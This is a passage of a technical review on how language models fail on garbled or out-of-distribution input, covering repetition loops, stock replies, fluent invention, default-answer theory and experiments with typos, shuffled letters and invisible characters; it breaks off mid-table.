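# How Language Models Fail on Heavily Corrupted Input, and Whether the Failures Fall into a Few Regular States

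## What counts as heavy perturbation and as a regular failure state

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that continue text. They mostly give readable, relevant replies to ordinary questions, but often don't when the input is garbled or very strange. People who work with these systems recognise some of the failures, such as repeating one sentence over and over, giving a stock apology, or confidently describing something that never happened. Do such failures fall into a small number of regular states, or do they only seem to because of how researchers measure them, where they cut the output off and which examples they print? The answer matters to people who test models for robustness or build monitors for abnormal behaviour, because a handful of known states is much easier to watch for than an open-ended variety.

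### How a model produces text

A model reads and writes tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. A program called the tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The network then computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A decoder uses those probabilities to pick one token. That token is added to the end of the text, and the network runs again on the longer text each time another token is needed.

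Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with a vocabulary of four tokens, each standing for something a customer-service system might do. After the words "refund order please", the raw scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking for clarification and −1.0 for denying the request. The probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

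where z_i is the token's score and T is the temperature, a setting that the operator chooses. The scores stay the same in every column below; only T changes.

| Next token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask to clarify | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here the order look-up. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 the system would ask for clarification about one time in seven. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, and the least likely tokens gain the most proportionally. For example, going from 1 to 2 makes a denial about four times as probable. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

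Greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same prompt, though in principle the output should be the same every time. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to the way servers process many users' requests in one batch. The batch size changes with the load, which changes the order of the additions. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks.

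One flipped or badly chosen token then affects everything after it, because it becomes part of the input for the next step. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text as a product, P(x) = Π P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}). Each token's probability depends on all the tokens before it, whether the user typed them or the decoder picked them. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and the decoder picks "Sydney". The next step starts from "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and sentences about the harbour are now more probable than sentences about Canberra. The model may correct itself later, but the wrong word stays in the context. Repetition can reinforce itself in the same way, since a token can become more probable each time it recurs (*DharmaOCR*, 2026).

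A language model generates text even when its input makes no sense, instead of returning an error message. Softmax still assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the decoder still picks one. The text ends when the decoder picks a special end marker or reaches the generation cap, the maximum number of tokens that the operator allows. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, stresses that the cap is part of the test set-up and not of the model. If the cap is too low, the text ends before a sound answer is complete, and the scoring program records a failure. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can use the whole cap on the working and leave the answer blank.

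What a model does with a strange prompt also depends on its training. The first and longest stage trains it only to predict the next token of existing documents. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it gets. In Lambert's example, a base model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?" may continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Further training on requests paired with responses produces a chat model, which answers that the capital is Paris.

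Chat models use a chat template, a set of hidden markers that label each part of the text as the operator's instructions, the user's message or the model's reply. The last marker in the prompt opens the reply. Without the template, a chat model receives text unlike its later training data. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) notes that such settings often yield degenerate text, which is full of repeated patterns and carries little meaning. Omitting the template therefore perturbs a chat model, whatever else the prompt contains.

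### The perturbations

A perturbation is any change to a model's input, internal values or word choice that moves it away from normal operating conditions. For example, a very high temperature is a perturbation that changes only the word choice. The evidence covers nine other perturbations.

| Perturbation | Example |
|---|---|
| Typos | "Waht is teh captial of Frnace?" |
| Shuffled letters | "aWth si hte ailtpac fo ncrFae?" |
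| Invisible characters | "What is the capital of France?" with a zero-width character after every letter |
| Random token strings | A run of Korean syllables, code fragments and musical symbols |
| One word repeated many times | "apple apple apple apple", for a thousand words |
| Defective tokens | A request to repeat a vocabulary entry that hardly ever occurred in the training text |
| Unanswerable questions | A request for 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five |
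| Noise added to internal values | A clear question, with random numbers added halfway through the network |
| The model's own output fed back | Each reply becomes the next prompt, for hundreds of rounds |

For random token strings, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, draw forty-token prompts that mix scripts and contain no clear request. The Olympic question comes from Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, who also ask for 25 manga by an artist they made up. Researchers also disturb internal values, the numbers the network computes in turning tokens into scores, in ways other than adding noise. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) switches off attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and in separate experiments adds a fixed pattern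 of numbers at one layer.

A perturbation counts as heavy when a human reader could recover the request only with effort or not at all. This definition suits damaged text but fits other rows of the table badly. Invisible characters leave a sentence legible on the screen but make the tokenizer split it into very different tokens, so damage that a reader cannot see may be severe for the model. An unanswerable question is out-of-distribution input, meaning it is unlike what the model learned from, but it isn't corrupt and any reader can understand it. Noise in the model's internal values leaves the text unchanged. Since no common scale equates a given share of scrambled letters with a given amount of noise, we can compare the kinds of failure across rows but can hardly compare the amount of perturbation.

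### The candidate output states

An output state is a recognisable kind of output that many different inputs can produce. Five candidates follow, with invented examples.

In a repetition loop, the model repeats a token, phrase or sentence pattern and does not stop by itself: "The river is long. The river is long. The river is long." *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes cases in which the model locks onto the repeated text in its first pass and continues until it reaches the length cap. In a looser variety, the model repeats the sentence pattern but changes some of the words: "I could mention rivers. No. I could mention lakes. No. I could mention ponds. No."

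Authors define repetition and degeneration differently. Ivgi and colleagues use "sequence repetition" only for text that repeats earlier text outright and call looser repetition "degenerate text", while *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) also counts incoherent output as degeneration. Two papers that report a rate of "degeneration" may therefore have counted different things.

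Another regular state is the stock reply, which can be a canned refusal ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that.") or a request for clarification ("Your message seems to be garbled. Could you send it again?"). Both are default responses, the answers a model gives when the input contains little information. Default responses also include a bare guess and "I don't know". A request for clarification is often the right reply to unreadable text and is a failure only when the original request was still legible, so an output can be in a regular state without being wrong. Base models have not been trained to answer a user, so both kinds of stock reply should be rarer in them.

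Fluent invention is text that reads well but is false, such as "Haru Tanemura's best-known manga, *The Salt Lantern*, ran for eleven volumes." Ivgi and colleagues made up Haru Tanemura, the artist. Fluent invention is usually called hallucination, which they define as content that is untrue relative to the model's training data and prompt. It can't be identified from the wording alone, so anyone counting inventions has to check facts.

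In incoherent drift, the text loses its topic or stops making sense, but doesn't settle into exact repetition, as in "The capital is a matter of rivers, and rivers keep their hours under the copper, which the window had already voted for." Drift is the hardest of the five states to define, because in practice the term tends to cover any bad output that doesn't fit the other four.

The last category is the empty reply. The decoder may have picked the end-of-sequence token immediately, a reasoning model may have used up its token limit before reaching an answer, or the provider's safety filter may have blocked the exchange. The user sees the same blank in each case, but a blank caused by the filter is not evidence of how the model fails.

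One reply can also pass through several states. A reasoning model might loop for most of its reasoning and still end with a polite request for clarification. A researcher who labels only the final answer would miss the loop.

### Four tests for regular failure

Calling failures "stereotyped" is a stronger claim than saying that odd outputs sometimes resemble one another. It can be checked with four tests: convergence, separation, persistence and generality. These are working tests for this report and don't come from a published standard.

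Failures converge if unlike inputs lead to the same few kinds of output. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different texts of twenty tokens, so every failure could look different. The size of that space proves little by itself, because sensible text also fills only a tiny part of it. A study provides better evidence if it fixes its categories beforehand, chooses its inputs without regard to the outcome, and still finds most of the outputs in a few categories. Printed examples cannot settle whether failures converge. Eshra and colleagues, for instance, say they chose their sample outputs to illustrate patterns, not to estimate how common the patterns are. Very broad categories do not help either, because any set of outputs would converge if the only labels were "repetitive" and "other".

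Separation means that few outputs lie between the kinds. Researchers often score repetition by how many short runs of words recur in a text. If loops are a separate state, the scores of many outputs should form two clusters with little between them, and a smooth spread would count against it. But if a researcher counts every output above some score as a loop, the count will show two kinds even when the scores are spread smoothly. Classifiers can mislead in the same way. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* uses one that sorts text into five classes, with no class for text that fits none of them: healthy speech, three groups of human language disorder, and "model scrambles", which covers stray brackets, formulaic repetition and similar model artifacts.

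A failure state is persistent if a model that enters it stays there. Loops and drift can be observed within a single reply, but only up to the token cap. Text that loops until the cap might have recovered later, and only a longer cap can show whether it would. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* stops its outputs at 180 tokens, applies a penalty that discourages repeated tokens, and leaves out replies of fewer than 20 characters. These settings are reasonable for a study of storytelling, but in a count of failure states they would make loops rarer and empty replies impossible. A refusal is over after one sentence, so its persistence depends on whether the model refuses again when the user retries or continues the conversation. Resending the identical prompt under greedy decoding is a poor check, because greedy decoding is supposed to give the same output each time.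 Repeating the prompt at a higher temperature or with small changes is a better test.

A failure state is general if it appears across different perturbations and models. Loops that appeared only in small base models under greedy decoding would be specific to those models and that decoder. Chat models from several companies may apologise in nearly the same words because they had similar training, so a shared phrase in refusals is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. A state can also meet one criterion but not another. For example, garbled prompts of every sort might lead to a request for clarification, which would be strong convergence, but the request might disappear as soon as the user added one readable word.

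## Theory and small-scale tests: do networks fall back on a default answer?

There is a theoretical reason to expect failures to converge. If a network can extract little from its input, its output must depend mostly on what it learned in training, which is the same for every input. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a measurable hypothesis, mainly for image classifiers, and a 2024 follow-up extended it to a language model. Later experiments, from 2025 and 2026, give good support to the claim that training determines the default, but much weaker support to the proposed mechanism.

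### The best answer that ignores the input

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and birds, and 60% of its training photographs show cats, 30% dogs and 10% birds. If it could not see the photograph, the best it could do would be to output those same percentages every time. Kang and colleagues call this the optimal constant solution and define it as

f*_constant = argmin_{f ∈ ℝ^m} (1/N) Σ_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i).

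Here N is the number of training examples, y_i is the correct label of example i, and m is how many numbers the network outputs. L is the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. The candidate f is one fixed list of m numbers, and argmin picks the list with the lowest average loss. The inputs appear nowhere in the formula. What the constant looks like depends on the loss:

| Loss | What the network outputs | Optimal constant |
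|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | A probability for each class | Each class's share of the training labels |
| Mean squared error | One or more numbers | The average training value |
| Gaussian negative log-likelihood | A number and a margin of error | The average label and the overall spread of the labels |

The hypothesis is that predictions move towards this constant as inputs become less like the training data. It went against the common view that networks behave erratically on strange inputs and are often confidently wrong.

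### Testing the hypothesis on eight datasets

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews, using the three losses in the table. They then tested them on shifted data, such as blurred faces, sketches of objects the networks had learned from photographs, and skin lesions from patients in another country.

To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a separate, simple classifier to distinguish the test inputs from the training inputs. The out-of-distribution score is the classifier's average confidence on the test set. It is 0.5 if the classifier cannot distinguish the two sets and 1 if it separates them perfectly. For each test set, they also calculated the average distance between the network's predictions and the constant. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions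 are, for two of the losses and the squared difference for the third.

Test sets with higher scores had predictions closer to the constant, and this trend was fairly consistent across losses and types of network. Networks that predicted a number with a margin of error gave wider margins as the shift grew. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that all of a network's outputs shrink towards zero on strange inputs, which would also make a classifier's probabilities more even but would not widen the margins.

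A network's outputs on a test set can move closer to the constant on average while some of them are still confident and wrong. The score is also affected by things other than damage. The paper points out that a batch of ordinary training images that all share one conspicuous feature would score as very unusual, though the network would handle them well.

The drift was also gradual, but this doesn't rule out separate failure states, because a decision rule can turn gradual drift into a sudden switch. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for assigning an image to each of ten classes, or for abstaining. A correct class earned +1, a wrong one −4 and abstaining 0. A class picked blindly is right one time in ten, so the constant prediction for every class is its average reward, 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. For abstaining, it is 0. As noise increased, the network's predictions moved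 towards these values. The system always chose the option with the highest predicted reward, so for any one image the choice switched from a class to abstaining in one step. An ordinary classifier, for which abstaining was never the correct label, kept naming classes.

### The shrinking-signal mechanism

A network layer computes σ(Wφ(x) + b), where φ(x) is the representation of input x from the previous layer, W is the layer's weight matrix, σ is a simple non-linear function, and b is the bias, a list of numbers that stays the same for every input. According to Kang and colleagues, training makes W respond strongly to only a few directions, the ones that training inputs tend to occupy. An unfamiliar input has a representation that lies partly outside those directions, so Wφ(x) is small and the next layer receives a weaker signal. These losses compound, so if each of ten layers passed on 80%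 of the usual signal, only about 11% would reach the end, and the biases would largely determine the output.

They checked each step in networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. As they rotated the digits or added noise to the photographs, the size of Wφ(x) fell in the later layers, and a smaller share of the representation lay along the main directions of W. They also calculated what a network would output if the signal at a late layer were zero and only the biases acted from there on, and the result was close to the optimal constant. The same trends appeared in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs, and in small networks with normalisation layers, which rescale the signal between layers.

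Their mathematical analysis covers simpler deep networks, which choose between two classes and have no biases except, in one version, at the last layer. Training pushes each weight matrix towards responding to a single direction, so an input's signal nearly vanishes if it misses that direction in any layer. The final bias depends only on the training examples closest to the decision boundary, so it matches the optimal constant only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the rest. The theorem shows that signals can collapse easily, but doesn't establish which corruptions will cause this.

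Some networks do not fall back on a default answer. When Kang and colleagues altered digits with an adversarial method, which computes small changes designed to mislead the network, the internal signals grew and the predictions moved away from the default answer. The same happened when they added impulse noise, which is scattered wrong pixels, to photographs of faces for a network that estimates age. The estimated ages rose with the noise, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The second exception is more worrying for the study of garbled text, since nobody designed the noise to fool the network. Corruption can by chance resemble something a network has learned to detect. For instance, a language model may process a random string with many brackets as computer code.

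### From classifiers to next-token prediction

The 2023 evidence on text was slight. It came from DistilBERT, a small language network, which assigned one label to each of the Amazon reviews. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the network had misclassified. That choice probably favoured the hypothesis, because classifiers tend to be less certain where they are wrong, and uncertain predictions usually lie closer to the constant. No model in the paper generated text token by token, so early mistakes could not affect later output.

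Not all networks fall back on a constant. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small networks to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. Outside that range, a network built from straight-line pieces continues its last piece, roughly 6x − 9, and the error grows without limit. They attribute the convergence in the 2023 experiments to features that such networks lack: softmax outputs, normalisation and inputs with very many dimensions. Language models have softmax and normalisation, so they are closer to the networks that converged. But softmax only guarantees that the probabilities add up to one, which is equally compatible with putting 99% on a single odd token and with returning to the constant.

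For a model that predicts the next token under cross-entropy, the optimal constant is how often each token occurs in the training text. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, looked for this fallback in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families. In every model they examined, a single direction in the matrix that turns the final internal state into token scores encoded the token frequencies. They could then split each prediction into two factors:

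p(w | context) ∝ p_unigram(w)^λ × L_context(w).

Here p_unigram(w) is the frequency of token w in the training text, L_context(w) is how strongly the context supports w, and λ is how much the prediction depends on frequency. When λ = 0, frequency has no effect, and a negative λ suppresses common tokens.

The weight λ rose as prompts became vaguer, for example from "In the Louvre, we can find the ..." to "In this world, we can find the ...". Over 200 encyclopaedia passages, λ fell quickly as readable context accumulated. It stayed high when Liu and colleagues shuffled the tokens, and when they spliced two articles together, it jumped at the join and then fell again. So λ depends on how much information the context holds, and a longer context alone does not lower it. Larger models generally relied on frequency less. In Llama-3.1-70B, λ dropped below zero once the context was long enough and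 informative. Of 13 variants with extra training in reasoning or mathematics, 12 relied on frequency significantly less than their base models.

This is the closest test of the hypothesis on language models so far, but it points to a different mechanism. These models normalise their final internal state just before computing token scores, which largely undoes any shrinking. Instead, the state turns towards the frequency direction. Many current models also have no output bias that could set a default answer. Even at a high λ, the context still affects the prediction, so shuffled text does not reduce it to token frequencies alone. Liu and colleagues measured λ while the models read existing passages, but did not test what the models would write after the shuffled ones.

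Few studies have measured signal size inside language models, and their results are hard to interpret. *ObfusQAte* (2025) reports that when questions were worded obscurely, the average size of the internal vectors in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B dropped at about layer 12 instead of layer 14. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026) found that vectors were smaller in 19 of 20 runs for prompts that combined concepts in unfamiliar ways. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that harder questions concentrated the final state in fewer dimensions, but its measure ignores the state's overall size, so it cannot show shrinking. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) warns that vector size differs enormously between model designs and is not a measure of uncertainty. Together, these results suggest that unfamiliar input changes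 the internal state in a fairly regular way, but they don't show that biases then decide the output.

### The blind guess in Llama 2 7B

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, moved from internal signals to answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, meaning that they trained the finished base model further on a specific task. Some fine-tuning questions concern things that the base model already learned, and it can link those questions to their answers. For the unfamiliar ones it has no such link, but it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer they usually get. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

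P_unf(y) = argmin_{P(y)} Σ_{(x_i, s_i) ∈ D_unf} L(P(y), s_i).

D_unf is the set of unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, x_i is a question, s_i is the target answer or reward attached to it, and P(y) is a distribution over answers that ignores the question. This is the optimal constant again, except that the sum runs only over the unfamiliar examples. The prediction is that the fine-tuned model will give this guess for later unfamiliar questions.

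The neatest test used four-option questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The lower the probability the base model gave to a question's correct answer, the more unfamiliar the researchers rated the question. They then made two fine-tuning sets, both of which spread the correct answers to familiar questions evenly over A, B, C and D. The first set did the same for unfamiliar questions, while in the second, half of the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were B and half were C.

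On familiar test questions, both models favoured the right letter. As the questions became less familiar, the first model approached 25% for each letter and the second approached 50% B and 50% C, even when the correct answer was A or D. If the second model's default had been based on the whole second set, it would have kept some probability on A and D, so the unfamiliar examples alone seem to have determined it.

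A second experiment fine-tuned models on three versions of TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. As questions became less familiar, the model trained only on true answers gave more wrong answers, while the model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often. The third model was a control, trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels attached to questions at random. It also said "I don't know", but no more often for unfamiliar questions than for familiar ones. Adding "I don't know" answers to the training data is therefore not enough to make a model admit ignorance when it should.

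These experiments are strong because only the labels changed, and the default answer shifted as the formula predicted. But their scope is narrow, because the test questions came from the same source as the fine-tuning questions and differed only in whether the model had learned the facts. Kang and colleagues explicitly set aside queries unlike the fine-tuning data, a group that includes garbled prompts, noting that models tend to answer such queries with nonsense.

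### How rewards choose between guessing and abstaining

The same argument works for reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Kang and colleagues gave Llama 2 a fifth option, E, for abstaining. A right answer earned +2 and a wrong one −3. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, so it is worth on average

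¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75.

Guessing is the better choice when abstaining scores −3, the same as a wrong answer, and abstaining is better when it scores 0. They trained one model under each rule. As questions became less familiar, the first model guessed at random and the second abstained by choosing E, as their scoring rules favoured. On the open-ended trivia questions, a blind guess is almost always wrong, so its expected score is barely above −3, but the model still loses nothing by guessing if abstaining also scores −3.

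Kang and colleagues also tested longer text, using plot summaries. They trained a reward model, a second network that rates answers, to give low ratings to claims it could not verify. Llama 2 trained with this reward model wrote summaries in which 80% of the stated facts were true, compared with 45% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its default for long answers had become a vague description. Asked about the puppet series *Sam and Friends*, the reward-trained version described it only as a series of short films with puppets, while the ordinary version described a small yellow dog and its owner.

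Later work generalized this calculation. Suppose a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −c. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − c(1 − p), so it should answer only if p is greater than c/(1 + c), as *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) sets out. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 100 puts it at 99%. With no penalty, any chance of being right makes guessing worthwhile, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that common training and evaluation practices reward guessing in this way. *TruthRL* (2025) compared training with and without a separate reward for abstaining. Abstention soon fell to nearly zero when the reward depended only on whether the answer was right, but it continued when abstaining scored 0 and an error scored −1.

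*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems with different penalties for wrong answers. Below a critical penalty, the model kept answering, even on most of the problems where its success rate was so low that abstaining would have scored higher on average. At 1.25 times the critical penalty, it abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training, and on 1% of the others. At four times the critical penalty, it abstained even on problems it had always solved.

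So the reward determines which default answer the model learns, but it doesn't reliably stop the model from giving that answer to questions that don't call for it. A monitor that treated every "I don't know" from that last model as a sign of unusual input would raise many false alarms.

### What decides that a question is unfamiliar

A network can use a default answer in the right places only if something in it distinguishes familiar questions from unfamiliar ones. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported in Transformer Circuits Thread that they had traced part of this mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Internal features that respond to famous names, such as Michael Jordan, activate features linked to knowing the answer and inhibit features linked to being unable to answer. By changing these features directly, the researchers could make the model answer questions it had no answer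 to, or decline questions it could have answered.

*Do I Know This Entity?*, also from 2025, found similar directions using a tool trained on a base model, and these directions also controlled refusals in the chat version. That fits the blind-guess account well, since the base model already separates known names from unknown ones and chat training adds a stock reply for the unknown ones.

The switch reacts to familiarity, which is a poor guide to whether the model has the answer. In one case the Anthropic team examined, a researcher's name was familiar to Claude, so it tried to name one of that person's papers and got it wrong. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don’t Know*, conclude more generally that a model's internal states reflect how it recalls knowledge, not whether the result is true. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025)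 tested small models on people absent from their training data. The models were less confident about these people than about those they had seen in training, but still too confident, so they only partly returned to a cautious default.

A model can also fall back on habit when its input is familiar. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) give the example of a person who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, even though the car needs to be there to be washed. They also asked eight configurations of recent models to choose between two similar scientists after reading a description with one decisive fact. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37%, and many errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately. Such answers are a kind of fallback,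 but they vary with which words in the prompt have strong associations, so fluent inventions can have a common cause and still differ between prompts.

### Defaults in chat models, and why loops need another explanation

If training determines the default, the same perturbation should produce different output states in differently trained models. A model trained to answer every question should make up an answer, while one trained to admit ignorance should say "I don't know". Developers should also be able to change the default without changing how much the model knows, as the Llama 2 experiments did. A chat model might respond to gibberish by asking for clarification if its training data paired unclear messages with such requests. Researchers can test this by sampling responses to unreadable prompts.

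The optimal constant and the blind guess don't predict repetition loops, because each describes a single answer and leaves out the effect of feeding earlier output back in as input. If a language model fell back completely on token frequencies at every step, greedy decoding would choose the most common token each time and print something like an endless row of commas, and sampling would give a jumble with many punctuation marks and articles. A model that writes "The river is long" a hundred times keeps choosing "river", which is not an especially common word, because it is already in the context. This loop comes from following the context too closely, while a model falls back on a default when it gets too little out of the context.

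## Experiments that damage readable text by measured amounts

A model should fall back on a default answer only when it can extract little from its input. To find out how much corruption it takes to reach that point, several research groups started with clear text and damaged it in steps. Models often handled text that people can barely read, yet failed on text that looks normal. Most of these experiments recorded only whether the answers were right, so they provide much better evidence of when models fail than of how they fail.

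### Typing errors in twelve languages

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that imitates human typing errors by replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key, adding or dropping a letter, or swapping two letters typed with different hands. They set the rate at 0, 10, 40 or 70 typos per hundred words, and left the instructions, digits and number words intact. They tested 18 models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, half base models and half chat models.

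All three families did worse as the typo rate rose, but their scores fell more on some tasks than on others. On XNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Qwen's chat models scored almost the same at 10% as on clean text, and OLMo's lost less than ten percentage points even at 70%. On MGSM, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen fell from about 40% correct to about 27%. Zhao and colleagues conclude that typos disrupt step-by-step reasoning more than classification.

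This contrast is partly due to guessing. XNLI has three possible answers, so a model that ignored the sentences would still get about a third right, while a blind guess at an arithmetic problem is nearly always wrong. One Gemma chat model, tested in four languages, scored 55.8% on XNLI at the 10% rate and 43.2% at 70%, losing more than half of its lead over guessing. Its arithmetic score fell from 53.8% to 38.8%, a loss of just over a quarter. A multiple-choice score can therefore seem to hold up even as the model gets closer to guessing blindly.

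The number of typos is also a poor measure of severity. At the 70% rate, the same Gemma model solved 38.8% of the arithmetic problems with realistic typos, but only 12.0% when the program ignored the keyboard layout. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because models have seen many real typing errors in training. The effect also varied by language. At the 10% rate, Qwen lost 5.6% of its score in English and 17.5% in Bengali.

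### Shuffled letters and invisible characters

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, used much heavier damage on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems in English. In one condition they shuffled all the letters within a word, so that a problem about a robe begins "A bero tskea 2 tsolb of uelb frebi". In another they made four typos in each chosen word: a deletion, a replacement, a swap and an insertion. Both methods spared digits and words of one or two letters. Qwen3-30B, answering without its long reasoning mode, scored as follows:

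| Share of eligible words damaged | Letters shuffled | Four typos per word |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| 30% | 71.6% | 48.2% |
| 50% | 60.5% | 29.5% |
| 70% | 51.3% | 12.2% |
| 100% | 40.7% | 1.1% |

Zhuo and colleagues describe the fully shuffled text as almost unreadable to humans, but the model solved two problems in five. They rate the typos as easier for people to read, but the typos lowered the model's accuracy far more, probably because shuffling keeps every letter of a word while deletions and replacements remove some.

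The 40.7% needs some caution because GSM8K has been public since 2021, so models may recognise some of the problems. When the researchers lengthened the problems with irrelevant background, accuracy also dropped to about 1% on fully shuffled text, although it rose slightly on less heavily shuffled text. They don't explain the drop. Either those figures contain a mistake or the ability to read fully shuffled text is very fragile.

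In the third condition, Zhuo and colleagues inserted one, two or three invisible characters, called Unicode variation selectors, after every visible character and space. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a reasoning model, solved 88.5% of the problems with one selector per character and 70.6% with three. Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% and 2.6%, and Llama 3.1 70B solved 10.0% and 1.1%.

Little of the drop in accuracy comes from the inserted characters breaking up the usual tokens. Given clean problems with each character as a separate token, Qwen3-30B scored 91.4% and Llama 88.3%. The models had more trouble ignoring the noise, especially when it varied. In one comparison, Qwen3-30B scored 67.1% when the same invisible character was inserted throughout and 2.2% when the characters came from the full set of 256.

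Llama's accuracy with one invisible character rose from 10.0% to 50.8% when the prompt included a single worked example of cleaning up the text first. The damaged text therefore still contained much of the information the model needed, and the original failure rate reflected the model's default way of handling the text as much as the damage itself.

Besides measuring accuracy, this experiment used another model to sort the replies by whether Llama restated the problem correctly, restated it with errors, or went straight to a solution. Without help, 95% of the replies went straight to a solution, and about nine in ten of those were wrong. With the example, every reply restated the problem, about half of them correctly. The sorting had no category for loops or refusals, so it cannot show how often they occurred.

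### How a scrambled word can be recovered

Well before these experiments, *Unnatural Error Correction* (2023) reported that GPT-4 could handle text even with all the letters in each word scrambled, which was very hard for other models of the time. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) examined why this is possible even though scrambling can turn different words into the same string. For example, "listen" and "silent" contain the same letters, and "form" and "from" also share their first and last letters.

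Such collisions are rare. Sperduti and Moreo took the roughly 1.09 million distinct words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, and put the letters of each in alphabetical order. Only about 1.27% ended up identical to another word. When they kept the first and last letters in place and sorted the rest, the share was about 0.12%. The letters alone are therefore enough to identify most words. But the exceptions include very common words, such as "how" and "who", so a reader still has to choose between candidates quite often.

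Context usually shows which word was meant. After "I have just signed the", "form" fits and "from" doesn't. To test this, Sperduti and Moreo hid the colliding words in millions of sentences and had BERT, an older language model that fills gaps in text, choose between the candidates. It chose the right word about 97% of the time, whether or not the first and last letters had stayed in place. Its errors were concentrated in certain words. When the hidden word was "spectre", it chose correctly only 39% of the time, and otherwise picked "sceptre".

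BERT had an easier task than a model reading a fully shuffled problem, because the rest of each sentence was intact. In fully shuffled text, the neighbouring words are uncertain too. Sperduti and Moreo did not test recent large models, but they cite *Word Form Matters* (2025), which combined five levels of scrambling with different amounts of intact context. It found that models relied more on a word's form than on its context.

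If models recover text in this way, moderate scrambling should mostly produce misreadings. A model that misreads "three" as "there" will write a fluent answer to a slightly different question, and its mistakes will vary with the words in the prompt. Loops and stock replies would become likely only once the model can no longer infer any particular reading from the letters and context.

### Whether each kind of damage leaves its own trace

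Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared six kinds of damage on 300 Wikipedia passages, using four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. They scored the outputs in two ways. Output divergence is the number of single edits needed to turn the model's continuation of the clean text into its continuation of the damaged text, divided by the length of the longer one. Negative log-likelihood measures how badly the model predicts a text of T tokens:

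NLL = −(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

For the smallest GPT-2, the average NLL was 3.9 on clean text. With 30% and 50% damage, the results were:

| Damage | Divergence at 30% | Divergence at 50% | NLL at 30% | NLL at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 0.93 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 0.85 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 0.67 | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 0.66 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
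| Synonyms | 0.42 | 0.54 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 0.51 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

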